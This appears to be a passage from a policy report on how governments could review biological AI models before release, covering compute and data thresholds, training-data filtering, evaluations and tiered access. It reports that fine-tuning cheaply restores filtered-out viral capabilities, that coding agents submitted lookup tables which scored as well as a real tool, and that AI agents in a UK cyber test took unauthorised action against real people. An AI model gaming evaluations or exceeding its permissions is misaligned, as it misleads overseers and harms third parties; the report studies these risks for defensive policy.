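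The preamble to the European Union's AI Act favours counting the compute used for everything done to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the original training run. They argue that scaling laws describe only that run, and that requiring a new measurement after each round of fine-tuning would bring many more developers under the rules. But they cite estimates that later improvements can help a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, and they suggest setting thresholds about ten times lower to allow for methods not yet invented. This is a fair compromise for chatbots, but it fits biology badly because a model may first be trained on the dangerous data in the small second round of training.

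A training threshold also doesn't count the compute used to run a model. Some chatbots give better answers if they have longer to work on a problem. A biologist can have a design model produce thousands of candidates and use a second model to pick the best. Kumar and Manning assume that 60% of AI compute already goes to things other than training released models, such as research experiments and running finished systems, and that this share will rise to 70% by 2027. It is unclear how much the extra compute improves biological designs, because good measurements are lacking.

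Combinations of models cause a similar problem. Suppose an AI agent, a system that can carry out long tasks by itself, runs on a chatbot trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and operates a protein tool trained with 10^20 FLOP. A compute rule would require the chatbot's developer to submit the chatbot, but the tool's developer would have no duty, and the person who connected the two might not have trained any model.

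### Choosing models by what they can do

The alternative is to regulate capabilities directly. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues gave examples of AI capabilities that might do part of the work of each kind of laboratory experiment that scientists and American officials already treat as risky. They would test first for capabilities that could help to start a pandemic in people, or a comparable outbreak among animals or plants. Toxins and diseases that don't spread would come later, because the harm they can do is limited.

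They advise against building the tests around a list of pathogens, partly because biologists increasingly combine parts of different organisms. Several of them later gave similar advice about the Biosecurity Data Levels.

The authors considered only one capability on their list fully realised and scientifically validated, the design of virus variants that can evade immunity. They cite the paper on EVEscape, the forecasting model that Curtis and colleagues praised for its value to public health. EVEscape is a strong counterexample for critics of compute thresholds. It took far less than 10^23 FLOP to train, and a threshold low enough to include it would include most of the field.

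Capability tests also need less updating than compute thresholds, because a test can stay the same even if a new method halves the compute that a task requires. But somebody has to decide how much ability is too much, and Pannu and colleagues want that settled before testing, as in the *Science* proposal. They cite an early limit from Anthropic as an example, which a model would exceed if it improved people's accuracy on advanced questions about biological weapons by 25% compared with using Google alone. A limit for a protein model would have to be quite different, since people can't ask it questions in English.

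If a model's capabilities trigger the duty to test it, somebody has to test the model to learn whether the duty applies. Compute and data thresholds are meant to avoid this circularity.

Halstead suggested that governments start by listing dangerous capabilities and then reading what developers have already published about their models. This would cost little, require no laboratory and produce no new hazardous knowledge, though he thought the results should stay confidential because they could draw attention to dangerous work. Officials could then decide which models deserved closer testing.

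### An index of biological tools

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, sorted AI-enabled biological tools into eight categories, ranging from protein engineering to the prediction of pathogens' properties. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), a presentation of the results, gives the total as 1,131 tools, slightly more than the 1,107 that Chan and colleagues cite. The researchers scored 57 of the most advanced tools on their potential for misuse, their maturity and how easily people could get them.

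| Rating | Number of tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action needed | 29 | 51% |

According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, several red tools can, for example, predict which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. More than 60% of the red tools are open source, so at least eight can no longer be recalled.

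The 13 red tools make up about a quarter of the 57, but the researchers picked those 57 because they were advanced, so the index does not show that a quarter of all biological tools are dangerous. The 13 are about 1% of the 1,131, although some of the others might also have been rated red if anyone had examined them as closely. A red rating is a reason to examine a tool further, not proof that it works as its developers claim. Zakaria recommends testing the priority tools urgently.

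The most useful finding for a legislator may be that the red group is small. If the true number is close to 13 tools, an agency could examine all of them properly. But the 57 tools came from 24 countries, so an American law would reach only some of their developers.

The index also dates quickly, since most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND is building an observatory that will search for new tools automatically, use a language model to sort them and pass the worrying ones to experts. RAND would publish summaries and share the details with trusted governments. It also plans a calculator that developers could use to estimate a model's risk from its features and their release plans.

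An index has a serious weakness as a legal trigger because it rates tools after their developers have described them in public, and by then the weights may be online.

### A rule in two stages

Heim and Koessler's first filter followed by tests is a way out of the circle, and the *Science* proposal has the same structure. What the proposal lacks, for biology, is a good first stage, and the evidence on compute suggests asking about several features instead of one. A developer might have to notify the agency if the answer to any of these questions was yes:

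- Did training the model take more than 10^23 FLOP, with biological sequences making up a large part of the data?
- Did the developer use restricted pathogen data, for example at BDL-3 or above?
- Is the model meant to predict or design traits of viruses that infect people or animals?

A laboratory with a small enzyme model would answer no to all three questions and have no further obligations. Evo 2 would be covered under the first question. A model like EVEscape, which is small and was trained on public data, would be covered only under the third. If a group fine-tuned an existing model, the agency could add the original compute to the total only when the new data concerned pathogens, so the wheat researchers would not be affected.

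The third question is the least reliable, because it depends on what developers say about their own work. It would also miss a general protein model that happened to work well on viruses. It therefore cannot replace the other two. It would cover some harmless public health projects, but these would only have to send the agency a short form unless officials had a reason to ask for more.

Epoch AI's database gives a rough idea of how many developers would have to fill in that form. Of the 1,009 models with information about their training data, 38 used GISAID, a collection of influenza and coronavirus sequences that mainly serves pathogen research. Some of those models don't predict a virus's traits, and some models that do will have used other data. Still, the count suggests dozens of notifications since September 2024 rather than hundreds. The agency could then use the list of capabilities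 of concern to choose a handful for full testing. The Frontier Model Forum narrows its own work on agents in a similar way, concentrating on tools that contribute materially to biological design and largely setting aside those for classification and quality control.

The index could help correct the first stage over time. If experts rated a tool red but its developer had answered no to all three questions, the questions would need changing. RAND and its partners could run a version of this check now by comparing the 13 red tools with the other 44 on training compute, data and purpose. Nobody appears to have published that comparison. If most of the red tools were trained with less compute than RoseTTAFold, Congress could drop the compute question for specialised models.

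## Whether leaving data out of training removes a capability

If Congress dropped the compute threshold for specialised models, officials would have to rely mainly on what data a developer had used. That makes sense only if a dangerous ability depends on particular data, and if somebody can keep those data away from people who would misuse them. Developers have deliberately left data out of several models, and the results suggest that the first condition often holds, at least for the models researchers have tested. Whether the second holds depends heavily on which data are left out.

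### Why biological models run short of data

A program can become very good at chess without studying human games, because its developers know the rules and it can learn by playing against itself millions of times. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) uses chess and Go to explain why biology is different. Biologists don't know most of the rules that connect a genome to the behaviour of a living thing. A model therefore has to find patterns in large collections of observations, and more computing power cannot replace data from experiments that nobody has done.

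Raw genetic sequence is plentiful. The NIH's Sequence Read Archive holds more than 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes). Protein structures are much rarer but unusually well curated. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a blog post about the Academies' report, says that AlphaFold's developers trained it on about 200,000 structures that scientists had determined by experiment and deposited in one databank over several decades.

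Most other biological data are fragmented. Laboratories use different formats and often don't record the context of a measurement in a standard way, so a developer can't simply combine their results. Judd describes American biological data as highly siloed.

The scarcest relevant data link a genetic change to its effect. Public databases hold millions of viral sequences, but according to the same post, few come with detailed measurements of how well the virus infects cells, causes disease or evades immunity. Even for the virus that causes COVID-19, such measurements cover only a small fraction of the possible mutations. This is unsurprising, because a genome of 30,000 letters can change at one letter in 90,000 ways and at two letters in about four billion ways.

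*Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* describes two phases in training a genome model. Developers first train the model to fill in missing letters, or predict the next one, across huge amounts of unlabelled DNA. They then use a much smaller set of labelled examples to teach it a particular task, such as finding the stretches of DNA that help to control genes.

An unlabelled viral sequence shows that a virus with that genetic sequence existed, so it could probably reproduce, but not how fast it spread or how ill it made people, which also depended on the people themselves. A laboratory measurement adds at least part of that missing information to the sequence.

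The data shortage that the blog post presents as reassuring lasts only until somebody collects the data. Private organisations have no duty to deposit their data in national repositories, so officials who followed the Academies' advice to watch for new datasets might not learn of a company's dataset until a model trained on it appeared.

### Evo 2 and ESM3 without viruses

The makers of Evo left certain viruses out of its training data as a precaution, which also created a rough test of whether excluding data removes a capability. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* explains that the first Evo was trained on about 300 billion letters of DNA from prokaryotes (single-celled organisms without a nucleus, such as bacteria) and from viruses that infect them.

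The developers trained Evo 2 on about 30 times as much data as Evo 1, adding genomes from humans, plants and other complex organisms. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* (2025) puts the total at more than 128,000 genomes. The developers again excluded pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms.

Evo 2 performed poorly on the viruses excluded from its training data. When users asked it for sequences of those viruses, it produced only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) measured the model's performance more exactly in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. They took 16 sets of laboratory results on viruses that infect people and checked whether a smaller version of Evo 2, with seven billion parameters,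 ranked the mutations in the same order as the experiments had. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation, the model averaged 0.034.

EvolutionaryScale took a similar precaution by leaving viral proteins out of the training data for the small version of ESM3 that it published. Bloomfield and colleagues report that this noticeably reduced the model's performance on tests involving viruses.

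These results are good evidence that the missing data mattered, but developers left the data out as a precaution, not as part of a controlled experiment. Nobody appears to have published a comparison between Evo 2 and an otherwise identical model trained on the excluded viruses as well. Some of Evo 2's poor performance might have another cause, since the effects of viral mutations may be hard for this kind of model to predict.

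The evidence also does not closely match the policy it supports. The paper that proposes the Biosecurity Data Levels reports no new experiments and relies largely on results from Evo 2 and ESM3. The developers of both models removed whole groups of viruses or their proteins from the training data, whereas the strictest controls would apply to measurements of what viruses do.

Nobody seems to have removed only the measurements of how mutations affect viruses from a model's training data to see what ability it lost. Bloomfield and colleagues ask for systematic tests of this sort. Researchers could start with bacteriophages, training the same model with and without these measurements. The result might not apply to human viruses, but it would at least test the assumption behind the upper tiers, that leaving such data out removes a capability.

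### A language model that never read the relevant papers

The best-controlled experiment concerns text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on the full dataset and the others on versions from which they had removed documents related to biological threats.

The researchers flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical terms. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. In a milder version, used only for the last phase, a second program checked the flagged documents and restored those that seemed harmless. This cut the share removed in that phase from 9.36% to 4.96%. The filtering needed less than 1% of the compute used for training, so cost would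 not be a good reason for a large company to skip it.

O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models with harmless questions on topics close to biological weapons. Anyone who always picked the longest of the four answers on the standard multiple-choice test would score 46%, so they kept only the 868 questions that other models could not answer from the options alone. They also prepared a harder test of 1,076 questions, in which the model judged each possible answer separately. On this test the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on general knowledge and common sense barely changed.

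The lack of knowledge was also fairly durable. Filtered models substantially resisted learning the missing material during 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the relevant kind of text. That is more than ten times as much training as models with safeguards added after training had withstood. Further training on unrelated text did not give the filtered models the knowledge.

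O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and none of the defences they tried withstood every attack. Their models were small and deliberately limited in capability, and the 2025 trial with beginners showed that answering questions is very different from helping someone in a laboratory. Failing a knowledge test is probably stronger evidence that a model is safe than passing is that it is dangerous, but a filtered model could still be useful for parts of a harmful project that the test did not cover.

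Other researchers have had less success with filtering. Two groups removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from training data, and their models were sometimes easier to manipulate afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that success depends on what the developer is trying to prevent. A model can pick up a general tendency such as rudeness from almost anywhere, whereas a precise technical fact may appear in only a few documents. If this explanation is right, filtering suits biosecurity better than most other problems, provided that the dangerous knowledge is concentrated in few places.

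The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, reasoning that a confident mistake might be harder to correct than a gap in knowledge. This did not help, and the models' scores sometimes went up.

### Scarce data and public data

Bloomfield et al. and Wei et al. both report that fine-tuning Evo 2, an open-weight model, restored some of the ability it lacked because data had been left out of its training.

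Both sides can cite this result. It strengthens the case that the ability depends on data, since the model improved after training on some of the data that had been left out. It also means that excluding public data from an open-weight model makes misuse less convenient but still possible. A reviewer who tested only the published version of Evo 2 would have found it nearly useless on human viruses and might have cleared it.

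The experiments differ in too many ways to be sure why the text models were more resistant. One possible reason is that viruses use the same genetic code as the cells they infect, so a genome model has already learned much of what it needs, whereas knowing one technical fact gives a text model little help in guessing another. The researchers also used different standards, with Wei and colleagues looking for better predictions and O'Brien and colleagues looking for correct answers.

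The decision by Evo's developers to exclude data doesn't bind other developers, either, and two ordinary scientific projects have trained models on large collections of viral sequences. LucaVirus, a model with one billion parameters, was built to cover viruses as widely as possible. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses with a unified nucleotide-protein language model* reports that LucaVirus's training data include the vast majority of catalogued viral sequences. Another group trained its models on 14,436 complete viral genomes from a public database, according to *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale using biologically induced sparse attention*.

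Excluding data from training should work much better when the data are scarce and someone controls access to them. Viral sequences are already on public servers around the world. But when a laboratory measures how thousands of mutations change a virus, at first only that laboratory has the results, and few others could easily repeat the work. If it keeps the data secure, a model trained without them is unlikely to be trained on them later.

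Even harmless data can be expensive to put together. O'Brien and colleagues used test questions and documents that had cost their original makers more than $200,000, and they think good data may become the main obstacle for anyone trying to undo a filter. They add that nobody has properly studied how much effort it would take to assemble dangerous material, or how well it would work.

A legislator can therefore use training data more reliably to identify models that need review than to identify those that don't. If a developer trained a model on restricted measurements, an agency has good reason to examine it. If a developer left out public viral sequences, the agency should give some credit for the precaution but still ask what the model could do if someone supplied them. The credit could reasonably be larger for a closed model, which the developer can monitor.

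### Whether a model could manage without the data

A model can produce new examples of a kind of thing it was trained on. Evo, which was trained on many natural bacteriophage genomes, designed new ones in 2025. Axios's summary of the argument for data controls, that AI systems can create applications based only on what is in their training data, is therefore too simple. A data threshold depends on models being much worse at producing kinds of things that were absent from their training data.

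Evo 2 ranked mutations in human viruses hardly better than chance after such viruses were left out of its training data, even though the data still included many bacteriophages and the human genome, which many of the excluded viruses depend on to reproduce. But this result covers only one family of models, and a much larger model might learn more from the same data. O'Brien and colleagues tested only one size of model and call for further research on how the effect of filtering changes as models grow.

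The upper tiers of the Biosecurity Data Levels also depend on the assumption that models can't predict a virus's behaviour from its genes alone. Bloomfield and colleagues base this assumption on how complicated and noisy cells and organisms are. It seems to fail already for at least one trait, since EVEscape forecasts immune escape without new measurements from the virus in question. Whether a virus spreads easily between people is probably much harder to predict.

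Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, argue that large collections of genomes could also contribute to advanced abilities, even if none of the organisms is regulated. They offer this as a possibility and cite no measurement of it. If this is true, a rule that listed sensitive datasets would miss a model that gained its abilities from a large quantity of harmless data, and the case for a compute threshold would be stronger.

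General-purpose models might fill part of the gap, because they were trained on the scientific papers in which biologists describe their results. Leaving those papers out of training would not be enough, because a model can still use text supplied with a question. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models 1,000 questions, each with the abstract of a paper that contained the answer, the models did well. The researchers point out that a search tool that can find the right passage for a model could also find it for a person, so the model may add little. This is a fair reply for a single fact, but it is less convincing when the task is to combine hundreds of papers, which few people have the time or training to do.

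A chatbot may recall from its training data that a certain mutation mattered in one experiment, but reading can't supply measurements of mutations that nobody has tested. Combining systems is probably the greater worry. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, note rapid progress in joining biological models to general-purpose reasoning models and agents. An official who checked only the biological model's training data would learn nothing about the general-purpose model's training data.

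Automated laboratories pose a different threat to the policy. If machines could test thousands of variants a week with little supervision, functional data would become cheaper and would no longer be scarce. The law could still require legitimate laboratories to protect their results, but a hostile government or a well-funded group might produce its own data. It would need the machines, the biological material and a safe place to work, so controls on equipment and DNA orders would then matter more than controls on data files.

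Simulated data is another possible substitute, and developers in some fields already train models on it. But a simulation needs rules, and biological models depend on data because those rules are not known. Simulating how a protein folds or moves is far more realistic than simulating an epidemic strain inside a human body.

### What researchers would lose

The people most affected by an exclusion are often those who work on defences. A model that contains no information about human viruses is of little use to a vaccine designer or a health official assessing a new variant. Evo's developers also excluded plant and animal viruses, harmless and dangerous alike, so scientists studying diseases of cassava or cattle lose out too.

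The National Academies committee thought this kind of overreach was hard to avoid. Because developers can't easily tell which features of the training data lead a neural network to a given prediction, they can't pick out in advance the few data points that would teach a model to make a virus more harmful while keeping those that would help it confirm that a vaccine made from a virus is safe. The committee concluded that the main option is to exclude large amounts of data, which would be impractical and more likely to hinder research.

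Evo 2's developers left a large amount of data out of training and still produced one of the most capable genome models. Arc Institute reports that it was more than 90% accurate at telling harmless mutations from potentially harmful ones in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. So leaving out the data didn't ruin the model for medicine in general, but the committee's prediction was about right for virology.

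*Deep Ignorance* is less informative about this cost than its headline result suggests. O'Brien and colleagues found little or no loss of general ability, and they tested harmless biology separately with questions from school and college courses. But they left virology and medical genetics out of that test because those subjects overlapped too much with the knowledge they were trying to remove. The test therefore doesn't show whether the model lost harmless knowledge that a virologist would need. They also warn that removing so much text could affect a model in ways standard tests don't detect.

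Better filters would reduce the damage. The second program did this by returning nearly half of the flagged documents. Restricting only new functional data, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose, would reduce the damage much further, since most virologists could keep using the sequences they use today. The committee's objection still has some force, because the same measurements can reveal both a dangerous mutation and a promising vaccine target.

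Keeping a model's training data secret also harms science, because other scientists will find it harder to catch the model's errors. In 2003 the NIH began to require data-sharing plans from researchers who sought more than $500,000 in direct costs, and in 2007 it dropped that minimum for studies that scan whole genomes for links to disease. The Academies' report suggests that one motive was to deal with published results that nobody could reproduce. The 2003 policy did let researchers ask for exemptions on grounds of biosafety or national security.

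Secure computer systems let approved scientists use restricted data but may not let them keep what they build with it. The NIH's All of Us programme, which Judd recommends as an example to follow, lets researchers train a machine-learning model inside its system but forbids them to take it out. The committee therefore doubted that the programme was a suitable example for governing the data behind biological AI. Under such rules, a university group that spent a year on a vaccine model might be able to publish its findings but not the model.

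Companies with closed models have an easier way to limit the loss. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train a model without the sensitive material, keep that material in a separate database, and give the model access to it only for trusted users, such as a vaccine laboratory. Academic developers who publish their weights can't restrict access by user in this way.

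## Whether review could be carried out and enforced

Suppose a university group wants to build a genome model that helps health officials choose vaccine strains. The group plans to train a 20-billion-parameter model on a trillion letters of genetic sequence, mostly from public databases. A partner laboratory will add unpublished measurements of how thousands of mutations affect a respiratory virus's ability to escape antibodies. Training will take about 1.2 × 10^23 operations, roughly a twentieth of the compute used for Evo 2. The group intends to publish the weights.

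No country appears to require a review of this model before release. Governments and researchers have tried most of the steps such a review would need, but mainly on chatbots, datasets and DNA orders.

### Notice before training

The group would first send the agency a short form stating the model's purpose and the compute and data it plans to use, all of which it knows before training begins. Officials could check the compute figure with a simple calculation and a cloud company's invoice. The data would be harder to check because the Biosecurity Data Levels are still a proposal and the partner's measurements have no official label.

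In 2011, a US federal advisory board reviewed two papers on viruses derived from bird flu that could spread between ferrets through the air. Two teams had already made the viruses, so the board could only argue about what should be published. It asked the journals to leave out key details, then accepted revised versions a few months later, and both papers appeared in 2012.

Early notice would also save the group money. Carter and Butchello (2026) point out in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), that developers of riskier tools can plan for restricted release, and build any online service they need, as part of the original project. A group that learns after two years' work that it can't publish its weights will probably have no budget left for another form of release.

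The agency couldn't decide much at this stage because there would be no model to test. But it could agree with the group on the tests and pass marks, and ask the partner laboratory to keep some of its measurements out of the training data for the evaluation.

### Testing for a danger without creating it

Evaluators need indirect tests because the most direct test would mean having the model design a more dangerous virus and then building it, which is what the law is meant to prevent. Even an unbuilt design could be hazardous if it leaked.

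One method is to compare the model's predictions with the results of past experiments, which requires no laboratory. BioRiskEval, the set of tests that Wei and colleagues used on Evo 2, measures how well a model predicts viral sequences, the effects of mutations, and virulence. The main risk is that the answers may have been in the model's training data, so the agency would want the measurements the partner has held back.

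Evaluators could also test a model by training a copy only on sequences collected before a certain date, then checking whether it predicts the variants that appeared later. EVEscape's developers did something similar with pre-pandemic data. The test produces no new information about the virus, but it requires training a second model, which could double the cost of compute.

Evaluators would have to test what an open-weight model can do after further training, as well as what it can do as submitted. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of ESM-2 models of different sizes. The filtered models did worse on viral proteins, especially those from viruses that infect people, and strict filtering worked better in larger models. But fine-tuning on the missing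 families restored the lost performance, and the computing time for this cost only about $80 even for the largest models. An agency could also afford this, so it should fine-tune the model itself before deciding whether the weights are safe to publish.

An evaluator who reads only a model's outputs may also miss information that the model contains. Wei and colleagues found that simple statistical methods could extract signals relevant to misuse from a model's internal calculations.

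Some abilities can't be tested against old data because they involve laboratory work. Evaluators can test these with harmless tasks instead. In their 2024 *Science* article, Bloomfield and colleagues suggested testing whether AI-run robots could build a benign pathogen from scratch without human help, as a proxy for building a dangerous one. According to Pannu and colleagues, scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory were testing in 2024 how well GPT-4o helped people with routine tasks such as keeping cells alive and separating samples in a centrifuge.

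Stand-ins can lead reviewers to overstate or understate a danger. Evo's success with bacteriophages, for example, may exaggerate the danger from more complex viruses that infect people. Conversely, the university's model would contain a lot of information about one respiratory virus but might do badly on bacteriophages, and a reviewer who relied on that result would clear a model that deserved restrictions.

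### Pass marks and their limits

If officials set the pass mark before the test, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose, it is harder for the agency to excuse a bad result. In the robot example, the mark might be the percentage of steps that the AI must complete by itself.

A good score can still be misleading. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, could rebuild biological AI tools. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio, gave each agent the training data, a description of the tool, one chip and 12 hours. The hardest tool to rebuild was RFdiffusion3, which generates new protein structures. GPT-5.6 Sol's versions scored about as well as the original, but they were only lookup tables that returned known structures.

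Claude Opus 5's two best attempts reached about 60% of the original's score. Almost none of their proteins contained a beta sheet, a common structural element found in 98 of the original's 100 designs. The researchers found both problems because they looked beyond the main score. An agency using a single pass mark would have counted the lookup tables as a successful copy.

Test results also depend on how much effort evaluators put in. The AI Security Institute reports that AI agents' measured abilities change when evaluators let them use more computing power. A determined user might therefore get more out of a low-scoring model than evaluators did in the time they had.

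Nobody has agreed on where the line should be for the university's model. Evo 2's near-zero score for ranking mutations in human viruses is obviously low, and a score of 0.9, where 1 is perfect, would worry most virologists. For scores in between, the agency would have to judge what a skilled person could do with predictions of that quality. It could set the line at a fixed margin above the best tool public on a particular date. That rule would be clear, but it would assume that the tools already public were acceptable.

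### What CAISI and the AI Security Institute can do now

Both the American and British governments have experience of testing chatbots for biological risk, but much less of testing biological models.

The British institute has roughly 100 employees, including weapons inspectors and public health researchers, according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It has tested leading chatbots in a real laboratory. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write feasible plans for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. The institute also found that novices with a chatbot could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, although that doesn't show they would have failed without one.

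The AI Security Institute's work on biological models is more recent. On 26 October 2026 it published posts on rebuilding biological tools with coding agents and on filtering the training data of protein models. It also advertised a job, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* (2026), with a September deadline. This research is useful, but the institute does not seem to have published a pre-release evaluation of a biological model.

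CAISI has further to go, because its testing had not yet covered biological models when Pannu testified in December 2025. But its predecessor asked for public comments on chemical and biological models in 2024, and SecureBio's *2025 in Review* mentions briefing CAISI staff who were working on biological standards. Early in 2026 CAISI was looking for contractors to run newly released open-weight models for testing, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews*. These contractors would help it examine models after release, when a reviewer can no longer restrict the weights.

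CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* urged CAISI to evaluate leading biological design tools, including non-commercial ones, with help from other agencies. The think tank also warned that the administration had proposed cutting the budgets of CAISI and NIST. If Congress required CAISI to review biological models but didn't give it the money to hire virologists, reviews would be long delayed or superficial.

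An agency would also need secure premises, since it would hold unreleased weights and the results of tests designed to find the worst a model could do. In 2026 the British institute disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and it has since changed the security of its evaluations.

### Who decides

American oversight of risky pathogen research offers some lessons about deciding what to review. A 2012 policy applied to 15 agents and toxins and seven kinds of experiment. Scientists could easily tell whether their work involved a listed agent, but the list left out many pathogens. From 2017, a federal panel was supposed to examine planned work on enhanced pandemic pathogens, yet funding officials referred only a handful of projects to it. Critics thought the officials were missing risky work, while supporters could say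 that the category of work requiring review was properly narrow. A mandatory review of AI models would face the same dispute if universities or funders decided which models to submit.

The July 2026 policy on high-risk research is meant to correct both problems. It replaces the limited list of pathogens with an approach based on the possible consequences of the research (Cobb, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, 2026). It also adds "independent, top-down assessments" of some projects (NIH, *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026).

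The policy was not due to take effect until mid-November, so there is no record yet of how well these assessments work. Experts interviewed for Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) fear that the policy's limits on carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

For models, the best arrangement is probably a short list of questions to decide who must notify the agency, followed by an independent judgement about consequences for the few models that officials select. The agency should give written reasons, partly because a refusal might be challenged in court on free-speech grounds.

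### Conditions short of a ban

The agency would rarely need to forbid release altogether. It could choose who gets access to the model and in what form, and Carter and Butchello's framework is the most detailed guide to that choice. They interviewed developers, funders and biosecurity experts, and sorted biological tools into four risk levels:

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it online |
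|---|---|---|---|
| 1: very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2: low | General protein or genome model with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3: medium | Designs variants of one gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4: high | Trained on high-risk pathogen genomes and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

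The university's model would probably be at level 3 or 4, because it would be trained on new measurements of a human virus. At level 4, the group could offer it online to vaccine researchers who had confirmed their identity, perhaps by video call, and shown that they belonged to the scientific community. A laboratory that wanted the weights would also have to document a specific project and agree not to pass them on.

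These checks are lighter than the ones DNA companies apply to their riskiest orders, which often require a biosafety officer's signed approval. But the framework is still stricter than current academic practice. At level 2, only identifiable users may download the full model, whereas anyone can download Evo 2.

Online access matters more for biological models than for chatbots. Chan and colleagues note that a biological model cannot recognize a user's intent or refuse a request, so nearly all the protection has to come from outside the model. The host can watch for requests about high-risk pathogens or unusual numbers of queries. But a vaccine designer and an attacker might both ask which mutations escape antibodies, and Carter and Butchello concede that many monitoring methods are underdeveloped.

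They also report a worry about fairness, because legitimacy checks tend to favour people at rich, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Some foreign scientists might distrust a platform run by the US government. One interviewee said that scientists might hesitate to identify themselves in case their research interests made them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. But an online service could help researchers who lack powerful computers or programming skills and could do little with the model's weights.

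NTI's framework is voluntary, and a regulator couldn't copy it directly into law. Its risk levels rely on examples and judgement. Early in 2026, NTI said its next steps were to define the tiers clearly and develop a platform to demonstrate managed access.

### Why publishing the weights is final

The agency can relax restrictions that prove too cautious, but it can't recall published weights, so it makes sense to release a borderline model in stages. The developer could offer online access for a year, while the agency monitored how people used the model and what new tools could do with it, and then apply to publish the weights. If the agency missed its deadline, the law could let online access begin automatically but still require approval to publish the weights.

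Staging helps only if the model is hard to rebuild, and an experiment by Muthupandiyan and colleagues suggests that simpler tools may not be. All four coding agents roughly matched a closed-source tool for designing molecules when given the full scientific paper. Claude Opus 5 also matched or beat the original score of ProteinMPNN, a well-known tool for designing protein sequences, even when given only the paper's abstract. The average attempt cost between $13 and $31, depending on the tool.

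These results are less alarming than they sound. The agents copied only selected functions and clearly failed to reproduce the most complex tool. They may have memorized published code during their own training. Most importantly, the researchers gave them the training data.

This suggests that the partner laboratory's measurements need more protection than the code for the university's model. The group could publish its code for other scientists to check, keep the measurements in a secure system and offer the trained model online. A copy built without the measurements would probably be worse at the task that concerned the reviewers.

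If the group later adds another virus to its training data, it should notify the agency again. The agency should also be able to reopen a decision when outside technology changes, including the chatbots that can run the model. It could then tighten the access rules for a hosted model, but if the weights had been published, it could only regulate people who fine-tune them on restricted data, because the data provider would know who they were.

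### The supply of evaluators

The tests can be inexpensive to run. Muthupandiyan and colleagues made 72 attempts to rebuild tools at an average of about $21 each, or around $1,500 in total, excluding the cost of staff and the machines that did the scoring. Qualified evaluators are scarce because they must understand virology and machine learning, know how weapons programmes succeed or fail, and be trustworthy enough to handle the answers. AI companies also want to hire them and can pay more.

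The FRONTIER Act would draw on private expertise by requiring the largest AI companies to hire licensed verification organisations. The Belfer Center has published a similar recommendation for biosecurity safeguards in frontier models. Under that recommendation, licensed private auditors would assess the safeguards, the government would define the required outcomes, and CAISI or NIST would supply technical standards.

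Using private evaluators could expand the supply of evaluators faster than civil-service hiring, but a company that chooses and pays its evaluator has some influence over it. A licence is also of little use until there is an agreed method for the evaluator to follow. The FRONTIER Act's market would produce few specialists in genome models, since its customers would be chatbot companies, and a university could hardly afford to hire an evaluator. For biological models, the agency would probably have to pay the evaluators itself and assign them to developers.

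A regulator would currently have few organisations to choose from. SecureBio wrote the biology tests that Reflection AI used, worked on the coding-agent study and has briefed CAISI. Using the available experts is sensible, but a regulator that relied on one non-profit for tests, staff training and advice would have trouble noticing that group's mistakes.

Restricted release also costs money after the review ends. Smaller organisations told Carter and Butchello about cloud hosting fees and legal bills, and somebody has to keep checking users after the original students have left. An academic who reviewed their framework in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* doubted that many university laboratories would adopt it, partly because of these costs. Carter and Butchello want research funders to offer free or cheap hosting to developers who manage access properly. If the government makes hosting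 a condition of release, it should probably pay the fees.

### Where the developers work

A US law would reach a large share of developers, but not all. Of 59 publications in Epoch AI's database of biological models, 58% had a US author, 19% a British one, 14% a Chinese one and 14% a German one, according to a 2024 article by Bloomfield and colleagues. The shares overlap because some publications had authors from more than one country. Of the 20 models trained with the most compute, 18 had a US author, and one of the other two was a modified version of a model from Meta, a US company.

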